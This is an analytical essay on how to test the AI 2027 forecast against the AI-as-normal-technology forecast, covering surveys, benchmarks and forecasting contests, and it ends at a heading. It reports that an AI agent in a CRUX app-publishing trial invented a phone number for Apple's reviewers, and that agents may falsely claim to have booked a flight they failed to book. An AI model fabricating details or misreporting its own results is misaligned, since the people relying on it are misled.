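# Testable predictions that separate transformative-AI forecasts from normal-technology forecasts

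## The two forecasts and where they part

Forecasters disagree about how soon artificial intelligence (AI) will change the economy. In the transformative-AI forecast, AI will take over the work of invention, including AI research itself, and so change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, within a decade or so. In the normal-technology forecast, AI will matter as much as electricity or the internet but take decades to have its full effect, because people and organisations adopt new technology slowly.

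The best-known statements of the two forecasts appeared in April 2025. If governments took drastic measures against a superintelligence that never arrived, those measures would do harm, while a plan that allowed decades for adjustment would fail if AI began to automate AI research within a few years. Telling early which forecast is closer to the truth requires observations that one makes likely and the other makes unlikely. These have been harder to find than the size of the disagreement suggests.

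### The transformative-AI forecast

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) predicts that superhuman AI will have a larger effect over the following decade than the Industrial Revolution did. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher. The forecast is written as a dated story that begins in mid-2025 with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks of many steps on a computer. These agents impress in demonstrations but do ordinary errands badly. The story then follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, as it builds the world's largest data centres, and splits into two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown". The forecast is based on trend extrapolation, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than a hundred people.

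The title "AI 2027" is easy to misread, so the authors published a note in November 2025 to clarify it. At publication they thought 2027 was the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), but their median estimates were somewhat later. A median estimate is the year by which a forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened, and it falls after the most likely year when long delays remain possible.

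The transformative-AI forecast relies on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round of research faster. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to the normal-technology camp, Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project expects this loop to begin within 2 to 10 years. The loop doesn't require a sudden jump. The team compares the curve of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but still too steep to ski down.

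In the same reply, the team says the adopters that matter most to its argument are the AI companies themselves, the government and the military. AI companies face little regulation, know how to use AI and can adopt new models immediately, so slow adoption elsewhere does little to delay the loop. The team expects that once the loop has produced superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), AI companies will use it against the remaining obstacles, for instance to get bureaucracies to cut red tape. The team concedes that factories are harder because they need robots and refitting, but does not think the difficulty is insurmountable.

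### The normal-technology forecast

The opposing text is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a normal technology can still have large effects. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), a keynote to a machine-learning conference, compares AI to the Industrial Revolution. The two camps therefore differ less over whether AI will be important than over how fast its effects will come and whether AI could ever escape human control.

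Narayanan and Kapoor offer their thesis as a description of present AI, a prediction and a prescription. The prescription complicates any test, because part of what they forecast is a choice they hope people will make, to keep AI as a tool under human control. They describe what they take to be the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. They argue that transformative economic and social effects will take decades, because a new technology passes through several stages, each with its own speed limit.

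Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models, that improve what AI can do. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the spread of the technology through firms, households and institutions, along with the changes in work, organisation and law that this requires. Narayanan follows one example through these stages in his World Bank slides, which, like the essay, are titled *AI as Normal Technology*. Language models are the invention, an AI code editor is the product, individuals who make simple apps with it are the early adopters, and extremely personalised software is the eventual adaptation.

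The stages also feed back into each other. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains that later stages need the output of earlier ones, but inventors also need lessons that come only from real use. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast chess with driving. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars went through a similar cycle of practice and improvement for over two decades, because safety limited how many cars could go on the road in each round. Tests done before real use can also mislead. A program for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's own validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms.

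The AI Futures Project replies that a teenager learns to drive in a few months. It argues that self-driving cars have taken two decades because present AI systems need so much data to learn, and that better systems should need less. This reply works better for driving than for Narayanan and Kapoor's other examples, drug testing and economic policy. Drug testers must wait for patients to respond, however much an AI system can learn from each result.

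### From capability to growth

Both camps can accept that AI capability (what AI can do) leads to automated research, then to adoption, productivity and growth, but disagree about where this chain stalls. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth not explained by increases in labour or capital. If a firm buys each worker a second machine, its labour productivity may rise with no change in TFP. Both rise if the firm produces more with the same hours and machines.

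Neither camp expects capability to stall soon, a point Narayanan and Kapoor stress but readers often miss. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a long causal chain separates a gain in capability from its effect on society, and that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI system. They predict slow effects even if capability continues to advance rapidly.

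The two camps disagree about automated research. Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect it to set off everything else in their forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this for two reasons. First, they point out that the number of AI papers has been doubling in less than two years while one design, the transformer, has dominated the field for most of a decade, so more research need not bring more new ideas. The AI Futures Project accepts that AI research could get stuck on established ideas in this way, but treats this as a risk rather than the expected course. The second reason matters more to Narayanan and Kapoor. Even if AI sped up research on AI methods without limit, better methods could not remove bottlenecks elsewhere, meaning steps that AI does not speed up and that therefore limit the whole process.

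The two camps disagree about how far AI has already been adopted and about whose behaviour sets the pace. Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise hospitals, courts and insurers, where errors have serious consequences and institutions move slowly. The AI Futures Project thinks the boldest users matter more than the most cautious. A doctor can type a treatment plan into a chatbot without asking the hospital, and the team cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, cites an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors used AI, but that majority included doctors who used it to transcribe dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. These figures can all be accurate, but they don't measure adoption intensity,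 which is the share of their work that people do with AI.

Even if AI is adopted quickly, Narayanan and Kapoor expect obstacles to turning that adoption into productivity gains. They argue that earlier technologies have already sped up much of what was easy to speed up, so the part of a job that AI takes over is seldom the bottleneck. In medicine, for example, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) note in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years unless regulators and researchers find better ways to run them. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that in law and scientific research, competitors all become more productive but use the gain against one another, which leaves society little better off.

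Narayanan and Kapoor expect the chain to end in familiar economic growth, with gradual improvement from year to year like that brought by electricity and the internet. Kokotajlo's team expects a break with all earlier economic history, because it thinks sufficiently capable AI would remove the obstacles in the middle of the chain without needing people to do it.

### The joint statement of November 2025

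In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, hosted a two-day workshop for members of both camps. Thomas Larsen came from the *AI 2027* team and Kapoor from the normal-technology side. Nicholas Carlini, a computer-security researcher who later organised the joint statement, also attended. The participants looked for near-term questions on which the two camps held strong and opposite views, but to their surprise they found none.

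Carlini then drafted a statement of what the camps had in common, and Kokotajlo, Larsen, Eli Lifland, Narayanan and Kapoor reworked it until it represented their views. Asterisk published it in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Much of it depends on the concept of "strong AGI", defined as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do, just as well but faster and cheaper, including learning on the job and adapting to new situations. Both camps agree that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI exists. They also agree that, until then, when AI automates one part of AI research, another part becomes the bottleneck, so research as a whole speeds up, but not dramatically.

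For the years to 2029 they agreed on the following expectations:

- Most existing benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, will saturate within a few years, meaning that AI will match or beat human experts on every task in them. By 2027 or 2028 a single AI system might do this on all the capability benchmarks in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5.
- AI may still fail at everyday errands. None of the authors would be much surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI could not reliably book a flight to Paris through an ordinary website.
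- AI may still be too unreliable in 2029 for settings that demand high assurance.
- Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029.
- In early 2029 the world will probably look much as it did in 2025. People will still do most jobs, and AI will not discover new science independently.

Several of these are statements about what is possible, so they exclude very little. An AI system that beats experts on every benchmark but makes mistakes when booking flights would be consistent with both forecasts. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, also only barely accepted its date for strong AGI. Their medians at the time were 2030, 2033 and 2035, respectively.

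In the statement, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their normal-technology view will have failed or stopped being useful if anyone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade. They do not think a laboratory can build such a system merely by enlarging today's language models. They expect it to need long contact with the real world, which would determine how quickly it could be developed. If strong AGI arrives by a slower route, they think their framework could still be useful.

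This condition is a weak test because it can be checked only once strong AGI is in use, when the world will already have visibly changed. Before then, the two forecasts largely overlap, because both allow for rising benchmark scores, patchy reliability and gradual adoption up to the point where AI automates AI research.

Each camp also has a principled reason to discount the earliest evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their view, since they never predicted that capability would stall. Kokotajlo's team can likewise discount slow adoption in hospitals or insurance firms, since its argument depends on AI companies, government and the military. Both replies are fair on their own terms, and together they rule out most of the headlines that people on either side like to cite. The evidence that matters more is about the intermediate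 steps, namely whether automated research really makes AI improve faster and whether faster improvement overcomes the obstacles outside the laboratory. The joint statement seems to reflect a similar conclusion, since it ends with a plan to develop shared measures that would distinguish the two futures before either arrives.

### Positions in late 2026

Since the joint statement, Kokotajlo has moved away from the shared expectation that strong AGI would probably not come before 2029. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that he now expects superintelligence in 2027 and puts the chance that an intelligence explosion before 2029 will produce AI more competent than any human expert above 50%. Ege Erdil, the researcher debating him, puts it at about 20%. The next two years are therefore a sharper test of Kokotajlo's forecast than they looked in November 2025.

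An intermediate position expects rapid AI progress but slow economic effects. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) holds that self-improvement is real and will bring a year or more of rapid progress without a runaway takeoff. In another essay in his newsletter, Interconnects, he says the AI industry is in the first five years of a fifty-year diffusion process.

Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their causal argument but now pay more attention to recursive self-improvement. In 2025 their essay barely discussed it, and they explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that external bottlenecks would stop it from leading to superintelligence. They added in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and was more likely to be wrong if AI did achieve self-improvement. By July 2026 Narayanan was defending the framework as correct "unless and until" a discontinuity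 such as self-improvement occurs, while denying that any laboratory milestone could suddenly put everyone out of work.

In November 2026 Kapoor and colleagues announced a new research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, and made measuring progress towards AI self-improvement the first item on its agenda. They call advanced AI a transformative general-purpose technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast society transforms. They think their first trials suggest that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research, and they plan to repeat the trials as models improve.

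Even a positive result would not be enough to persuade them of the other forecast. In a September 2026 note, Narayanan distinguished six steps that people tend to conflate: delegating tasks to AI, automating the tasks, automating a whole process, faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion. He argues that no step guarantees the next. He expects that AI could do every task anyone can specify in most office jobs and people would still slow the process down, because the work between the tasks is hard to write down and somebody has to do it. Kokotajlo's team expects AI to learn that work too.

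## How an observation can tell the forecasts apart

An observation favours one forecast over another only if it was more probable under that forecast. The likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation under one forecast divided by its probability under the other, measures how strongly the observation favours one of them. When the ratio is close to 1, even an impressive observation gives little reason to prefer either forecast.

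### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that fast productivity growth in 2027 to 2029 has a probability of 0.5 under the transformative-AI forecast and 0.1 under the normal-technology forecast. The likelihood ratio is then 5. A reader who starts out thinking the two forecasts equally likely has odds of 1 to 1. If productivity does grow fast, the reader multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, following Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief. The odds become 5 to 1, and the reader's belief in the transformative-AI forecast rises from 50% to 83%.

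If productivity does not grow fast, the same reader should change their mind much less. Slow growth had a probability of 0.5 under the transformative-AI forecast and 0.9 under the normal-technology forecast, a ratio of about 0.56, so belief in the transformative-AI forecast falls only to 36%. Fast growth would be stronger evidence, but before the data arrive, this reader should give it a probability of only 0.3.

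Other tests are lopsided the opposite way. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the transformative-AI forecast gives a 95% chance that engineers at AI companies will hand AI a larger share of their work each year until 2029, and the normal-technology forecast gives a 60% chance. If this happened, belief in the transformative-AI forecast would rise from 50% to only 61%, but if it didn't, that belief would fall to 11%.

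People who agree on the ratio can still disagree afterwards if they started with different probabilities. Someone who initially gave the transformative-AI forecast a 10% chance would raise that to 36% after seeing fast productivity growth, and would still think it the less likely of the two. Readers can also easily count the same evidence twice. Fast productivity growth usually brings fast growth in gross domestic product (GDP), so a reader who sees both should not multiply the odds by 5 twice.

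### What a usable test needs

A claim can serve as a test only if it includes a number, a date, and a named source that will settle the result, and if the forecasts differ before that date. Many claims in this debate fail at least one of these conditions.

The joint statement of November 2025 predicts that AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet. The prediction has no number, and its authors admitted they found the idea hard to formalise. A number also needs a definition of what it refers to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, cites a survey of AI researchers whose median year for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047. Their median for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to put the machines to work, was 2116.

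According to Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the *AI 2027* team thinks AI will probably become reliable at everyday errands, such as booking a flight, within ten years, while Narayanan and Kapoor think this will take "much longer". Because "much longer" doesn't specify a date, we couldn't tell whether Narayanan and Kapoor had been right if AI became reliable in 2040.

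Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should rethink their longer timelines if AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. They set a threshold but don't name a source that would show whether it has been met. One company might count lines of code and another hours of work, and they could report very different percentages for the same laboratory.

A claim can have a number, a date and a source and still not help tell the forecasts apart. For example, the joint statement's forecast about benchmarks is easy to check, but both camps share it, so the result would have a likelihood ratio close to 1.

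A claim such as "US labour productivity will grow by more than 3% a year on average from 2027 to 2029, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics" becomes a test once the two camps assign it different probabilities.

Outsiders can sometimes make a vague forecast testable by restating it. Anthropic has predicted very powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restates that prediction precisely enough to test and puts its probability at about 6%. The essay also says it would have been better if Anthropic had made intermediate predictions, so that readers could judge the forecast before the deadline. Restating a forecast this way works only if the original forecaster accepts the new wording. Otherwise, a failed prediction can turn into an argument about what the forecaster meant.

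### Probabilities from expert panels

A likelihood ratio needs two probabilities, and the two camps have seldom supplied them. Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis is especially hard to derive probabilities from, because they say in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that its core is a causal framework and not any specific impact. Expert panels can supply some of the missing probabilities with conditional forecasts, which state what a person expects if something else happens first.

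The largest exercise of this kind comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) has a final sample of 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate prediction, and 401 members of the public. They answered between October 2025 and February 2026 and took eight hours on average.

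They considered three scenarios for what AI can do by 2030:

- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student and handles half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day.
- In the moderate scenario, it handles almost all freelance programming jobs of five days, and robotaxis can drive wherever people can.
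- In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and AI researchers compress years of research into months or days.

The scenarios describe what AI can do but not how widely it is used. An ability counts only if AI has it as cheaply and reliably as a person, and respondents could assume that regulation or habit would delay its use. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%.

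The table gives the economists' median forecasts. Growth rates are annual averages over the five years to 2030, and the overall forecast is what they expect without assuming any scenario.

| Measure | Recent value | Overall forecast for 2030 | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 2.0% | 3.3% |
| Labour productivity growth | 1.9% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
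| Adults in work or looking for it | 62.6% | 61.0% | 61.5% | about 59% |
| Working hours assisted by generative AI | 3.4% | 10.1% | 8.0% | 24.2% |

The economists expected total factor productivity to grow by 1.2% a year overall and by 2.0% in the rapid scenario, compared with 1.0% recently. They put unemployment in 2030 at 5% in the slow scenario and 6% in the rapid one. For 2050, their median growth rate in the rapid scenario was only 3.5%. The AI specialists forecast 5.3%, which is far below the roughly 30% that some writers on explosive growth discuss.

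Economists most often explained why such capable AI would change growth so little by pointing to the decades that passed before electricity, cars and personal computers raised productivity. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that many of the survey respondents with the highest growth forecasts expected AI to bring scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh these obstacles. Some of them doubted that US GDP would still be a relevant measure in a world changed that much. If they are right, GDP is a poor way to tell the forecasts apart.

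These forecasts allow a rough likelihood calculation with real numbers. In the forecasts pooled by Karger and colleagues, economists put the chance that GDP growth would average more than 4.7% a year over the period at about one in four under the rapid scenario, and at less than one in ten overall. An economist who started with a 14% belief in the rapid scenario should raise it to at least 35% after growth that high. Otherwise the economist should lower it only to about 12%, so the absence of a boom is weak evidence, as in the invented example.

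The surveyed economists disagreed more about the economics than about how capable AI would become. Karger and colleagues found that about 84% of the spread in growth forecasts for 2030 came from individual economists' uncertainty about their own forecasts, 16.1% from disagreement about growth at a given level of AI ability, and 0.3% from disagreement about how capable AI would become. For labour force participation in 2050, the two kinds of disagreement accounted for 39.7% and 0.2%. An earlier analysis by Cunningham had concluded the opposite, that forecasters disagree about the AI and not about the economics.

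The 0.3% figure probably understates how much views about AI's abilities matter in the wider debate. The calculation merges the slow and moderate scenarios, so it counts two economists who disagree about which of those is coming as agreeing about AI. This may not matter much, since the economists' median growth forecasts for the two scenarios were only 0.6 percentage points apart. More seriously, these economists expect even rapid AI to add only about one percentage point to growth, so whether they expect rapid AI makes little difference to their forecasts. A sample with more people who expect an intelligence explosion could produce a quite different figure. Karger and colleagues also warn that respondents may have interpreted the scenarios differently, and that the historical charts on the survey page may have pulled forecasts towards past values.

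A second group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, provides a partial check. It questions computer scientists, economists, and people from AI companies and policy institutes every month over three years. In February 2026, its members gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than the survey's respondents had, but their economic forecasts were similar.

A likelihood ratio needs a probability under each forecast, and the survey supplies only one of the two. Economists who imagine superhuman AI and still predict 3.3% growth are describing something close to the normal-technology forecast with fast progress in the laboratory, so their numbers are a reasonable guide to what that forecast makes probable. Kokotajlo's team thinks such AI would remove the obstacles the economists list, which makes the same numbers a poor guide to what the team should expect. The team would have to provide its own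 probabilities for the same measures and dates.

### The metrics that the two camps promised

The joint statement told readers to "stay tuned" for shared metrics that were in development. A year later, none seem to have appeared.

Members of each camp have meanwhile done related work separately. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project invited readers to forecast that year's benchmark scores, revenues, public opinion and productivity boost from AI. On the other side, Kapoor and Narayanan helped found CRUX, a project that gives AI agents long, messy real-world tasks. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., 2026) describes the method. Its co-authors include Helen Toner and Steve Newman, who also organised the July 2025 workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, but no one who wrote *AI 2027*.

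In the first CRUX trial, an agent had to build a simple breathing-exercise app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent wrote and submitted the app in 45 minutes for about $25, and Apple approved it ten days later. Kapoor and colleagues had to step in once, when the agent could not find login details they had already given it. The agent also invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers. The whole trial cost about $1,000, nearly all of it spent on the agent repeatedly checking whether Apple had replied.

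The trial is good evidence that agents can deal with a real approval process, which most benchmarks leave out. It is less useful for choosing between the forecasts. Kapoor and colleagues want to find the upper limit of what agents can do, so they run each task only once or a few times and let people help with incidental obstacles. The two camps disagree more about what happens after AI has an ability. We also can't say how much the agent's success should change anyone's view without a probability from each camp beforehand.

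*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), a later CRUX study, comes closer to the dispute by testing a question that matters to both camps. Agents tried to answer the central question of an unpublished research paper, and the researchers who wrote the paper graded the result, so the test specifies who judges it.

### Evidence that both sides can claim

Better measurements may not settle the argument, because each camp can reconcile the same result with its own forecast. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on the July 2025 workshop, found that people who expected rapid progress and people who expected an early plateau both held assumptions that let them explain away contrary evidence as temporary.

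One example is that AI models were poor at operating a mouse and keyboard. To someone who expects slow progress, this looks like a sign of limited general intelligence. Someone who expects fast progress can blame the software that connects the model to the computer, and predict that models will catch up quickly once that software improves. Conversely, when AI takes over a growing share of research tasks, people who expect fast progress see each automated task as helping to automate the next. People who expect slow progress reply that AI is taking the tasks that are easiest to describe and check, and will soon run out of them.

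Behind these readings are different models of how automation proceeds. Toner and colleagues describe four:

- In the "explosion" model, AI does more and more of the research, and each improvement speeds up the next.
- In the "fizzle" model, AI also takes over more of the research, but the discoveries become too small to sustain the acceleration.
- In the Amdahl's law model, named after a rule in computing, bottlenecks hold research back. If AI did 80% of the work instantly and the other 20% took as long as before, research would go at most five times as fast.
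- In the "expanding pie" model, progress keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

All four models predict that AI companies will use more AI in their research over the next few years. Reports of rising use therefore have a likelihood ratio near 1, though they are among the easiest evidence to get. A lack of visible change in the wider economy is not decisive either. Toner and colleagues warn that research could accelerate enormously in secret inside AI companies, with few visible effects until the resulting systems are used outside those companies.

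Toner and colleagues suggest measurements that should eventually distinguish the models. One is the amount of computing power that companies need to train a model to a fixed standard. If that amount falls faster and faster as AI takes over research, that would support the explosion model. Another is whether researchers keep having to take on new kinds of work that AI can't do, as the expanding-pie model predicts. They also propose tracking how quickly AI moves from engineering to running experiments, then to proposing ideas and finally to setting research strategy. But evidence about the last stages may come only shortly before full automation.

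Part of the difficulty lies outside AI research. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that people disagree about whether AI will transform society mainly because they view history and technological change differently, and less because they disagree on technical facts. Someone who sees history as a series of accelerating breakthroughs will find the catch-up story more natural than someone who remembers how long electricity took to change society.

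An excuse for a bad result often implies a prediction. If poor software explains why AI fails at using a computer, the failures should largely disappear within some stated time after better software arrives. If AI has been doing only the easy research tasks, the share of tasks it can do should level off while difficult ones remain. Each camp can attach a number, a date and a probability to its prediction before the next result comes in, which makes the same explanation much harder to reuse.

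## Benchmarks, forecasting and persuasion

What AI systems can do is the first link in the chain from AI capability to economic growth, and researchers have measured it more than any other, mostly with benchmark scores. These scores hardly separate the two forecasts, since both camps expected AI to match people on most existing benchmarks within a few years. In 2025, however, Narayanan and Kapoor said they expected AI to do little or no better than trained people at forecasting world events and at persuading people to act against their own interests. Anyone who expects superintelligence should expect AI to overtake people at both.

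### Benchmark scores and real work

The joint statement in Asterisk accepts that AI could outscore the best people, without special tuning for each test, even on tests whose makers present them as measures of general intelligence, such as the ARC-AGI puzzles.

The two camps disagree about what such a result would mean. Narayanan and Kapoor think the benchmarks have poor construct validity, meaning they do not measure the ability people take them to measure. An AI system could outperform every person on SWE-bench, a collection of real coding problems, and still be unable to do a software engineer's job. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland accept that there is a gap between benchmark scores and usefulness but think it is smaller. They regard some benchmarks as important evidence of how close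 AI is to automating AI research. One is RE-Bench, which consists of AI research tasks.

According to Second Thoughts, one reason for the gap is that benchmark designers need tasks that a computer can grade from public data, so they leave out much of what makes professional work hard, especially its dependence on context.

How well AI does on a mathematics test can depend heavily on what the graders count. In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, had thirty experts grade five AI systems on ten problems. The best system solved nine, two more than in the previous round, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven without help from other software. Measured by correct answers, the test is nearly saturated. But the reviewers found adequate citations in only four of Astra's ten solutions, and they gave a third of the best system's answers negative marks for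 exposition. A mathematician would have had to do more work on many of these proofs before publishing them.

The camps disagree about the size of the gap between benchmark scores and performance on the job, so another saturated benchmark will not settle much. Measuring both a benchmark and the job it is supposed to represent for several years would help more.

### Booking a flight

One test in the joint statement is whether, by the end of 2029, AI can book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website as reliably as a travel agent. A travel agent might choose an inconvenient departure time but will not send a customer to London by accident. Both camps think an AI system in 2029 might still get lost on the website, fail to book anything and then falsely claim to have made the booking. They say much the same about filing taxes and scheduling meetings.

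Their shared explanation is that rare errors take many different forms, and fixing the common errors leaves the rare ones in place. An AI system can therefore perform well on average but far worse than any person in its worst cases. A demonstration shows only that a system can succeed. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) points out that OpenAI launched its ChatGPT agent in July 2025 with an animation of it booking a trip on Expedia. Few people took up such agents.

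Both forecasts imply that AI will likely still fail this test at the end of 2029. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the flaws to last well beyond 2035, and even the *AI 2027* team thinks only that developers will plausibly fix them by late 2030. Success by the end of 2029 would be more informative, because it would come a little early for the *AI 2027* team and very early for Narayanan and Kapoor. But the statement doesn't specify how reliable the AI must be, and a 95% success rate that looks good on a benchmark would still fail one traveller in twenty.

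### Forecasting: the prediction

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams, and especially when those teams have simple automated tools. They think there are few real tasks, such as chess, where human limitations are severe enough for AI to far outperform people. In their view, many other tasks, including this kind of forecasting, have a high "irreducible error", meaning error that no forecaster could avoid because the events are partly random, and trained people are already close to that limit.

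In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, *AI 2027* co-author Scott Alexander called Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction a great test case. He had thought about it longer than about any of their other predictions without finding a decisive refutation. If AI levels off here after matching the best people, he thought Narayanan and Kapoor might also be right about other abilities, including research. If it keeps improving, he expected it to keep improving at those abilities too. He thought there should be a decisive answer within two years.

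### Forecasting: ForecastBench

Two ongoing competitions provide evidence on the prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the survey of economists, compares AI systems with superforecasters on ForecastBench. ForecastBench uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and someone who always forecasts 50% scores 0.25.

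In October 2025 the best AI model scored 0.101 on forecasting and the superforecasters scored 0.081, where lower is better, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* At the rate AI was improving, the institute expected it to match the superforecasters in late 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

AI systems drew level with superforecasters somewhat early. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed several AI systems whose accuracy was not statistically distinguishable from that of superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models. A test of whether it was as accurate as the superforecasters gave a p-value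 of 0.41, which means that equally accurate forecasters would differ by at least that much about 41% of the time by chance. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16.

The comparison is indirect because the latest AI systems answered none of the questions that the superforecasters did. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, on a random sample of 200 questions, and have not competed since. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore adjusts every score for question difficulty. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* describes the method. The institute warns that the comparison grows less reliable with time, and that the results fit AI matching the superforecasters better than AI beating them.

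Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the answer, disputes even the claim that AI systems have reached parity with superforecasters. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although experiments have shown that teams consistently beat individuals. The company also suspects the AI systems of copying prices from prediction markets, where people bet on events. About half of the benchmark's question types come from these markets, and forecasters see the current market price. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

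Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, followed up this suspicion in *The Copier Line* by comparing 527 ForecastBench entrants, human and AI, with the market prices they had been shown. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Dominus found that none had beaten the price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median forecast came closest. The market questions are therefore evidence that the best AI systems and the best people can both roughly match a price they are shown, but they provide little evidence about which would forecast better without one.

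### Forecasting: Metaculus

The forecasting website Metaculus avoids several of these problems. It has bots, which are AI systems built for forecasting, answer the same new questions as a team of ten professional forecasters, and it hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. The bot team consists of the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions. In the spring 2026 season, Metaculus compared the two teams on 99 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter.

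The head-to-head score compares the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to the actual outcome. On a yes-or-no question, it is 100 times the difference between the natural logarithms of those probabilities, bots' minus professionals'. Zero is a draw, and a negative score means the professionals did better. If the professionals gave 70% to something that happened, the bots would score about −20 by giving it 57% and about −1.25 by giving it 69%.

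| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals | Statistically clear win for the professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, found no evidence that either team was better in summer (p = 0.935). Nine of the ten individual professionals beat every individual bot in spring, but only four did in summer. The professionals' large lead on Metaculus, which Good Judgment had cited in its reply to the Forecasting Research Institute, has since disappeared.

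The spring questions ranged from sport to nuclear risk, so they test Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about geopolitics only loosely. The bots led by 3.47 points on the 21 numerical questions, while the professionals led by 2.51 on the 63 yes-or-no questions, the usual form for questions about elections and wars. Metaculus warns against reading much into such small samples.

Other, less rigorous contests gave similar results. On 20 August 2026, bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in the summer Metaculus Cup, an open tournament that had not yet finished. De Neufville (2026) works with Preseen, a company that enters a bot, but compares such tournaments to exhibition matches in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. By November, Alexander (2026) judged in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI equalled or beat the best people on ordinary questions. The researchers he consulted thought it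 was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock-market crash.

Elections, the example that Narayanan and Kapoor gave, remain the gap in this evidence. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compared superforecasters with a prediction market on 16 US races, but did not include an AI system. The superforecasters had the better Brier score, 0.086 against the market's 0.101, assuming the Democrat would win a race in Alaska that was still too close to call. This suggests that market prices are not the limit of forecasting accuracy, though 16 races decided on one night are a small sample.

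### Whether the forecasting prediction is failing

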